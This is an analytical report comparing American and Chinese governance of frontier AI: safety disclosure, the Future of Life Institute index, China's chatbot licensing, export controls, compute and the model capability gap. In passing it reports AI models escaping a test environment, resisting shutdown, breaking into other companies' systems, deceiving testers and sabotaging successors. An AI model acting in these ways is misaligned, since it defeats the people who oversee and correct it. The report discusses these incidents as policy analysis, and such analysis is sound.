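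Few of the results have reached the public. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a safety result to the specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by the time the model came out. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

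These figures count only what the companies published. The companies have almost certainly tested far more in private, because the CAC requires tests before a public release. The count also starts in 2021, before safety reports were common anywhere, and it covers only Chinese companies, so it cannot show how much better American ones do. But a company that promises openness and publishes nothing about most of its models has not kept that part of its promise.

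None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), has published its own safety framework. The reviewers wrote that the companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, and that leaving everything to the government's guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about the gravest risks. The state has not set red lines for frontier models either. This weakens the defense a Chinese executive might offer, that setting red lines is the state's job and a company that announced its own would be overstepping.

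The reviewers found Z.ai more open than the other two Chinese companies, with some measures against the dangers of using its models internally. They also found that Alibaba Cloud disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey. One American company, xAI, did not answer either.

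Chinese executives have given little sign that they would slow down by choice. Zhipu plans to build a self-training model, and Eric Xu has suggested that Chinese developers speed up. Amodei, by contrast, writes that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let AI models build their own successors without people involved or understanding the process. Zhipu has announced that step as a goal, while Amodei's company, which is much closer to being able to take it, is already taking the steps before it. However, two remarks can't represent a whole industry, and the heads of DeepSeek and Tencent have said too little in public to establish their companies' views.

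### An index of nine companies

The index allows a more systematic comparison. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies from published documents, test results and a survey, and organized it under 37 headings in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in each area against an absolute standard, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each heading. The institute then averaged their grades. The overall score uses the American grade-point scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

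| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D- (0.88) | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | C- | F | D- | F |
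| xAI | US | F (0.65) | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. But the spread among the American companies is much wider than the gap between the two averages, and two of the three Chinese companies scored higher than xAI. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best on current harms, where they beat both Meta and xAI. That area includes how models perform on standard safety tests, and Chinese rules on what a chatbot may say probably help there. Both did worst on assessing risks and on existential safety, the areas that bear on loss of control. No company did well on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+ and two of the five American companies failed.

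The Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek have both improved slightly since the summer of 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave them 0.62 and 0.37 respectively. Anthropic's score has barely changed from 2.64, and xAI's has fallen from 1.23. The institute has since changed some of its headings, so small differences mean little.

The method favors the Americans in some ways. Companies that publish more give the graders more to reward, and the grades reveal little about what a secretive company does in private. Five of the ten headings on information sharing concern whether a company took part in schemes of the G7, the European Union or the 2024 Seoul summit, answered the institute's own survey, or endorsed a statement on superintelligence. The institute called for a pause in 2023, and one of the graders, Krueger, speaks at protests calling for one. On the other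 hand, Zeng Yi was also a grader, and a panel of worried experts has no obvious reason to be lenient with American labs.

The evidence also stops at June 3, 2026, so the graders did not know about the escape from OpenAI's test, Anthropic's delay or TC260's third framework. A newer edition might show a wider gap between the leading labs and the rest, or lower grades for the leaders because of the incidents.

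### Three actors on three measures

| | What they say | What they have written down | What they have given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party-state | Xi speaks of loss of control in general terms; TC260 and *Qiushi* describe runaway self-improvement | Binding rules on public AI services; the most extreme risks appear mainly in TC260's non-binding framework | No publicly known slowdown of frontier development for fear of losing control |
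| US labs | The most specific warnings, some with probabilities, alongside a refusal to stop alone | Detailed frameworks that the labs wrote and can rewrite; weakened pledges to pause | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait; OpenAI's reduced development |
| Chinese labs | Few statements by leaders; Zhipu aims for self-training models | The commitments of December 2024; no framework from the three companies in the index | No publicly known delay for fear of losing control |
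| Ahead | US labs | US labs on detail, the Party-state on binding force | US labs, by a small margin |

The first column is the safest to judge because speech is public. Even in that column, "US labs" mostly means Anthropic, OpenAI and the employees who signed the letter. The reviewers found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' conduct in business or on legislation.

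The evidence is too thin to rank the Party-state and Chinese labs on sacrifice. An American company that delays a model has reasons to announce it, since the news pleases worried employees and, apparently, shareholders. If the CAC quietly told a developer to hold back a model that had resisted shutdown in a test, neither would have much reason to say so. Caution is also hard to tell from necessity in China, where a model may be late simply because its developer has too few chips. The blank entries in the table mean only that nobody has shown a sacrifice, and there may still have been one.

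### Who knows more, and who can act

The table suggests that American labs know more about the danger than Beijing does, but that only Beijing is free to act on it right away. The first point is largely true. American labs built and tested the models that broke into other companies' systems this summer, and they can study unreleased models that no Chinese official has seen. But this advantage is temporary. American labs publish much of what they find, and TC260's framework already mentions industry reports of this kind. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, their developers will soon see the same behavior, provided they look for it.

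The labs are freer than this conclusion suggests. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to delay its training run, and its investors bid the shares up. The company keeps going partly because Amodei judges that people can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

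That freedom runs out after some months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If Beijing seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. A six-week delay by one company is a much weaker signal, and Beijing may not see it as a signal at all, because Amodei announced it in an essay insisting that authoritarian states must not get there first.

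Beijing is less free to slow down than its power over companies implies, because the Party has at least as much reason as Anthropic to fear slowing down alone. Its narrower advantage is that it could order every Chinese lab to slow down at once, so that none would lose ground to another, whereas Anthropic cannot stop OpenAI. That advantage would matter in a slowdown only if the state regulated how developers train their models as firmly as it regulates what chatbots say.

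## Whether the Chinese state would control developers more strictly

The Chinese state does not yet control developers more strictly. China's main binding rules on generative AI apply when a company offers a model to the public, and they do not limit the pace of training. People who expect the Party to restrain AI more firmly than American companies restrain themselves usually base this on its control of the internet, which is a fair measure of its power over companies. Whether that power would extend to a dangerous training run depends on what Chinese regulators check and when.

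### How a chatbot wins approval

The basic rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before serving the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text limits this requirement to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials generally apply that phrase to any chatbot or image generator open to the public, so the change narrowed the requirement less than the wording suggests.

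Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced together how the process works from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a ChinaTalk contributor.) The lawyers said the procedure was poorly formalized and kept changing, so some details may be out of date. It went roughly like this:

1. The company enters its algorithm in a registry that the CAC created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. This step is largely a formality.
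2. For a public product, the company then makes a second and much harder filing. It tests the model and submits the results, along with its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC, so that officials, or contractors working for them, can question the model before launch.
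4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. Strictly speaking nobody fails, but a company can stay in this loop for a long time.
5. Once the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list, and officials stay in touch with the company after launch. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service.

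An app that only passes its users' questions to a model already on the list can skip most of this and register with the local office.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports that lawyers say many companies now only have to register their assessments. Sheehan thinks regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding their acceptance until they felt a model was safe. Bit Wise's account fits Sheehan's view better, since officials can keep a chatbot offline for as long as they dislike its answers. American regulators have no comparable routine power.

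By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) ("Notice on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing, September to October 2026"). Only 439 services had completed the full filing by the end of June 2025, according to MLex (2025). The CAC accepted 133 full filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024, when the total was below 200, that the agency was already struggling to keep up. The CAC now either has far more testers or spends less time testing each model.

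### What the tests look for

For their own tests, companies follow *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offenses such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

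A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of them. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. The company must update the questions monthly and a list of at least 10,000 keywords weekly.

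The checks begin with the training data. A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy", a label that covers all the listed risks except inaccurate and unhelpful answers. During training, the developer must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality, audit its code for security flaws and inspect the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behavior). None of these requirements limits the size of the model.

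The standard is formally only a recommendation. But Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that, according to a Chinese company that sells compliance services, provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. Bit Wise concluded that political censorship was the 2024 draft's "bottom line". The final version keeps the same emphasis, requiring at least 50 test questions for each political or discriminatory risk and only 20 for each of the others.

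None of the 31 risks involves a model that deceives its testers, copies itself or resists shutdown. In a technical document of February 2024, TC260 had told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, replicate, modify themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it left this passage out when it turned the document into a draft national standard three months later. The committee has since described these dangers at length in its voluntary frameworks, but they are not on the list that a company must test against to get its chatbot approved.

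The testing method has limits too. According to Bit Wise, the draft only required companies to ask plain questions and did not require them to try to trick the model. A chatbot could therefore pass and still give a forbidden answer to a user who disguised the request.

China's newer AI rules go well beyond censorship and give users real protections, but they have little to do with losing control of AI. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* reports that since July 2026, companies offering AI companions and other humanlike services have had to watch for signs of emotional dependence and step in when a user seems addicted or distressed. This rule may be stricter than anything most American users have. In July the authorities were also building a benchmark to test models for problems including data leaks and hallucinations (confident false answers), according to Chen (2026) in *China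 works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement in 2026 has centered on the labeling of AI-generated content. The CAC penalized apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for labeling violations, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*.

A defender of the Chinese system could answer that it is easier to redirect a licensing system than to create one, and Bit Wise makes a similar point. The CAC already has access to models before launch, and companies are used to obeying it. It could quickly add questions about weapons. But testing whether a model will escape from its environment or sabotage its successor takes long experiments by specialists, and it has to happen before the company that built the model uses it widely in-house.

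### What never reaches the regulator

That last condition is the hardest to meet under the current rules. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Zhipu could therefore build the self-training model it has announced, run thousands of copies and have them design the next model before filing anything with the CAC. Recursive self-improvement would happen in this period, and so could a Chinese version of the Hugging Face incident, since a lab may run such security tests before any official has an account.

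The rules are also vague about changes after approval. A company has to repeat its safety assessment after an "important" update, but it does the assessment itself, and Bit Wise found little in the draft to explain which updates count as important. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded one changed filing, compared with the 133 new ones. Some developers may file a new version as a new service. Even so, companies update their models so often that the regulator probably doesn't review most changes.

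Open-weight models are even harder to control, because people can run them without the developer. A Chinese company that hosts an open-weight model for the public, or adjusts one, generally has to make its own full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a firm that sells help with such filings. Someone who downloads the model for private use does not have to, and the CAC has no authority over foreign companies that run it abroad.

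In October 2026 Beijing moved to close part of this gap. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents, to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Companies would have to register before exporting them. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that six days after the proposal, the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian announced that both developers had already registered and received permission to release models openly and license them abroad. If that is right, two of China's best-known AI companies complied with a rule that was still open for public comment, which an American company seems very unlikely to do.

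The draft would let the state stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model, which is more control than Washington has over open weights at home. But the draft's stated targets are data, sensitive uses and computing power. For example, it would ban the export of models trained on what the state calls "core data". Foreigners could still use any Chinese model through a website or app, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), and a company barred from exporting a model could still train it.

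### The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The best evidence of how harshly the Party can treat Chinese companies predates ChatGPT. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, just before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. That July they opened a cybersecurity investigation into Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, days after it listed its shares in New York. They also wrecked a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars, and state bodies took board seats at some technology companies.

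Most of this took about eight months. An American antitrust case against a single company can last longer than that before it reaches trial.

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment explains why the Party felt able to impose strict rules. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021 and technology companies had very high valuations, so leaders thought the country could withstand the damage. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. They expected strict rules to steer innovation rather than hold it back. The Party also had political motives, including Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality and its approaching hundredth anniversary.

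The crackdown's effect on the economy is hard to isolate because it overlapped with the pandemic lockdowns and a collapse in the property market. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government stopped publishing the figure for a time. Protests against the lockdowns broke out in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared and new American export controls seemed to threaten China's supply of chips. Leaders now needed the companies they had been punishing. They gave the NDRC, the economic planning agency, more influence over AI policy, and the CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled her analysis of the final version "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

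The crackdown suggests that the Party could impose a slowdown quickly but might not sustain it. The Party eased off after about two years, when the economy weakened and a foreign rival moved ahead. A slowdown of frontier AI might have to last longer, and both conditions could easily recur during it. The zero-Covid policy is a partial counterexample, since the Party kept it up for nearly three years despite the enormous damage it caused. But Xi had tied his own reputation to that policy, and the public could see the disease killing people abroad.

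The targets of the crackdown were also easy to see, since a company can't hide a share sale or a ride-hailing app with hundreds of millions of users. Regulators would have to know about a training run before they could stop it, and no rule currently requires companies to report one.

### What the Singer-Sheehan thesis predicts now

Singer and Sheehan think the crackdown was part of a cycle in which Beijing tightens control when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

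| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Invested heavily and made few rules |
| Early 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US in important areas | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Cracked down on companies; regulated algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; high youth unemployment | Softened its generative AI rules; postponed an AI law |
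| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Required labels on AI content; pushed companies and officials to adopt AI |

They consider the present period unusual because the two drivers conflict for the first time. Confidence in the technology pushes the state toward control, while a weak economy pushes it toward promoting growth. But the drivers arguably conflicted in the first period they describe, too. The economy was growing well then, yet the state made few rules because it thought China was behind. That suggests confidence matters more than growth, though the technology was also so new that there was less to regulate. The thesis rests on only three completed periods, so it is better treated as a plausible pattern than as a law.

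In 2026 the two drivers still diverge. At a press conference on July 31, the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said that AI industries were growing by more than 30% and that China's AI computing capacity was 2.8 times what it had been a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* ("AI Law: NDRC to Speed Up Legislation and Respond to AI's Impact on the Economy and Jobs"). A colleague of Jiang's acknowledged that the economy still faced difficulties. The economy grew by 4.5% in the third quarter, helped by technology exports, according to China Briefing.

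If Jiang's confidence is typical, the thesis predicts tighter control, and the rules on humanlike AI and the proposed export controls fit that prediction. But Chinese leaders may compare their models with Mythos rather than with last year's Chinese models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, evidently does, since he has warned that Mythos could endanger China's infrastructure. Leaders who made this comparison would feel behind, and the thesis would then predict looser rules. Singer and Sheehan give no way to tell in advance which comparison China's leaders will make.

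Tighter state control has not slowed Chinese AI development. After DeepSeek's success, authorities in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to what might be state secrets. Few American AI researchers would accept such restrictions. Yet these measures keep DeepSeek's people and ideas in China, which probably helps the company more than it slows it down. Beijing could therefore tighten its control over AI without accepting a slowdown.

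### Local officials, evasive labs and bad news

If the Party's leaders decided to slow frontier AI, they would still have to enforce the decision. *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's treaty plan, would have each country set up regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" and the power to shut down training runs. China has no such regulators, because every agency answers to the Party. Much of the everyday enforcement also falls to local governments with their own interests.

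Provincial and city leaders have long earned promotion by delivering growth and investment. Liaoning, an old industrial province in the northeast, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Anhui supports its local champion, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Guizhou is counting on data centers. An official whose career depends on such a company has a strong incentive to warn it before an inspection or to make the figures in a report look better.

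When Beijing set out to clean the air in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by underreporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. The cheating declined only after the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. This is partly reassuring for AI, since China has only a handful of frontier labs to watch, compared with thousands of smokestacks. But an unreported training run leaves no visible sign like the dirty air that anyone in Beijing could see.

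The labs could cheat as well. If the limit applied to the compute in each training run, a developer could train several models just below it and combine them, or buy chips on the gray market and leave them out of its accounts. It could also train a smaller model and give it more computing power when it answers. Companies already have some practice at hiding things from regulators. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, cited by Bit Wise, argues that developers can use forbidden training data and conceal it from the CAC. Developers in other countries could use the same tricks, but a Chinese engineer who exposed one would be taking a much greater risk than an American, who could go to a newspaper or, in California, report it to the state with legal protection.

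This matters most for accidents, because engineers learn how AI systems go wrong from small failures, and a government that wants to prevent a large one needs to hear about them. The CAC publishes the filings it accepts but never those that are stuck. Under the Interim Measures, companies must report illegal content to regulators, and officials must protect the commercial and state secrets they learn during inspections. An alarming test result could therefore remain known only to a company and its regulator indefinitely.

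News of an AI incident might not even reach Beijing. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new form of pneumonia. The habit of silencing such warnings can keep bad news from Beijing as well as from foreigners. American labs are not especially candid either, but OpenAI and Anthropic did publish their incidents in July.

### What binds American labs

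The claim that China controls developers more strictly also assumes that American labs face only the limits they set themselves. That was nearly true in 2024 but is less so now. Three states have passed laws covering the largest frontier developers, and the White House has added a voluntary agreement. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws, and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) describes the agreement's deadlines.

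| Measure | Takes effect | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
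| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Voluntary: set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to the White House deadlines. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. No court could enforce the deadlines or the standards, and the companies could presumably withdraw, though that would annoy an administration that has already used export controls against Anthropic.

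The state laws address loss of control of AI much more directly than China's binding rules do. California's statute requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks, including a model evading the control of its developer or user, and it covers models that a company uses only internally.

The American laws are also much gentler. They mostly require companies to publish, report and admit auditors. A company writes its own safety framework and, if it meets these requirements, can still decide what to train and when to release it. The fines are small, whereas the CAC can take a company's product offline. Mills puts the maximum fine under SB 53 at $1 million, which is also the limit for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them.

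Which system is stricter therefore depends on the stage of development. A Chinese company faces a much stricter regulator when it launches a chatbot. Before launch, a large American company has more legal duties concerning catastrophic risk, at least on paper. Neither needs permission for a training run, the step that most proposals for a slowdown would restrict.

### Power, will and the promised AI law

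The Party clearly has the power to restrain its developers. It has halted a giant share sale at the last minute, it can hold back a chatbot over its answers about Taiwan, and DeepSeek's employees reportedly gave up their passports. The Party would need new reporting rules and its own inspectors to control training, but it built a licensing system for chatbots within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

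There is much less evidence that the Party wants to use this power against the risk of losing control of AI. It has had the means since at least 2023 and has used them to control political content, protect users, regulate data and retain talent. When growth and safety conflicted after ChatGPT, it chose growth. The Party might still act if it were frightened, since the crackdown, which few foreign investors expected, showed how suddenly it can change course. But censorship, though it shows the state's power over developers, doesn't prove that Beijing would keep a promise to slow down. Censorship protects the Party from a danger it has feared for decades, while a slowdown would require it to give up growth and power to avoid a danger that Xi has mentioned in a single phrase.

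The next evidence may come from a national AI law. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, announced that China would speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation"). Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI. China still has no national law devoted to AI, but the plans have become somewhat firmer since March, when the justice minister said only that the government would speed up its research on one.

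"Whole life cycle" is the most interesting part because a model's life cycle begins with training. Standards for that stage could require companies to report large training runs, test models before using them internally or keep people in charge of AI research. But they could also repeat existing rules on clean training data, which Chinese officials describe as life-cycle management in other contexts.

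The announcement came from the NDRC, whose main concern is growth, which makes the milder version more likely. When Jiang first promised in July to speed up the law, he put it at the end of a list that started with faster innovation in large models and agents, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) ("NDRC: Will Speed Up the Legislative Process for the AI Law"). He also repeated Xi's line about a horse that should run both fast and steadily. If the draft still requires developers to notify the state before a large training run, Beijing will have imposed, without a treaty, a requirement that no American law contains.

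## What China would gain or lose by slowing down

The Party could order Chinese developers to slow down, but it would first consider what China would be giving up. A country about to overtake its rival loses more from a slowdown than one falling further behind, and published measurements of Chinese AI can support the view that China is in either position.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

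The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from a little over 300 points in May 2023 to 39 points in March 2026. The 2023 figure is based on scores in Fortune (2026), which gives more than 1,300 points for OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than 1,000 for the best Chinese model. The 2026 figure is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Hajdari cited the shrinking gap in July as a reason to doubt that China would slow down, but gave the 2023 gap as more than 1,300 points, which was GPT-4's score.

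Both numbers are scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores much as chess federations rate players. On the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time, while a 300-point lead would make it about 85%. The gap has really narrowed, but the 2.7% difference that many reports quote means almost nothing, because the percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* equates it with seven months of progress and calls this parity. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". If the newspaper meant Arena scores, it was mistaken, because Stanford HAI shows DeepSeek's R1 model only 0.4% behind in February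 2025.

Arena scores have also become a poor way to tell the strongest models apart. In the scores the Chinese technology site IT Home published for the week of November 16, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,503 points, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which led the table in March. Few people would choose the older model for a week of programming, but a voter who reads one answer from each may not notice the difference. Stanford HAI itself warns that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

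The gap is much larger on harder tests. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index around tasks such as running scientific research in a terminal and changing software well enough for the project's maintainer to accept the change. About 60% of the new index comes from tests with private questions or answers, so developers cannot train for them. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old index and 12 points behind on the new one. American companies then released stronger models, and by early December the gap had grown to 18 points, according to Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur writing for the news site TMTPost.

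| What it measures | Date (2026) | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users' votes | March | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 |
| Arena users' votes | November | 1,527 | 1,488 | 39 |
| Index of harder tasks | October | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| Index of harder tasks | December | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The Chinese model in the last two rows is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released in October. The best Chinese models that people could download scored 32, below Anthropic's small and cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. Kimi led every other model, though, on one of the nine tests in October, a set of command-line tasks.

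The gap between US and Chinese models is easier to relate to a slowdown when it is measured in months rather than points. The research group Epoch AI compared when each country's models reached a given level of capability. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In May 2026, the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind.

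In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), a result that gave Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) its headline. But Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in hacking tests that the British and American testing institutes ran a week later. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate set of 41 hacking tasks, Kimi K3 never took full control of its target, while the best American models did so in about 20.

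China is probably seven to nine months behind the US, and further behind on the long, difficult tasks that matter most for automated AI research. The nine-month figure matches Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap has probably widened since the summer, though one strong Chinese release could narrow it again.

### Chips that China can't buy or rent

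Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies found two ways around the restrictions, renting and smuggling.

Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia processors could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. In November the US Commerce Department closed this route with a rule that treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a license to rent large blocks of them. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licenses for chip sales to five more countries. Cloud companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off their Chinese customers. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm's findings,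 reports that the rule has already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business.

SemiAnalysis also calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). House Democrats want to know whether officials mishandled an investigation into suspected diversion through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Smuggling on this scale would weaken McGuire's forecast of a lead of eighteen months or more, because he based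 it on what China could make for itself.

From Beijing's perspective, US export controls already impose a slowdown on China alone and give it nothing in return. If Washington offered a joint slowdown but kept the controls, Chinese developers would face both limits, while American developers would face only the agreed slowdown. Even an official who fears losing control of AI could reasonably object to those terms.

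But a slowdown could also give China time to make more of its own chips. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). By the end of June it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That shows the model was popular and probably cheap, but not that it was at the frontier. If frontier training stopped for two years while chip factories kept working, China could resume with far more domestic hardware than it has now. American negotiators will notice this too, and may want a slowdown to be short or to cover chip production.

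### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Qi Ruifeng explains that this has become more valuable because the outputs can show how the stronger model works through a task. When a strong model repairs a large program, the useful part is the record of how it found the fault, ran tests, failed and tried again, rather than the final few lines of code. A developer with few chips can collect thousands of these records and train its own model to work the same way.

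In February Anthropic disclosed that people connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It reported a larger campaign in September and has made records of such exchanges harder to collect. The Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details. American security agencies then accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, on an "industrial scale". According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Chinese officials defended the practice in July as a standard technique, and one American official called it the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

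Nobody outside the companies can say who is right about how much distillation matters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks. This is plausible because a distilled model would learn the original's everyday skills better than its rare ones, but a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern.

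Qi Ruifeng thinks a more important change is under way inside the American labs. In November METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, probably mainly because the company used AI in its research. METR stressed that the estimate was uncertain. If it is roughly right, a company with a better model can build its next one faster, and a lead that used to stay at seven months could keep growing. Chinese developers would also benefit less from American progress, since they would have less to distill. Qi concedes that there is not yet enough evidence of a lasting split of this kind.

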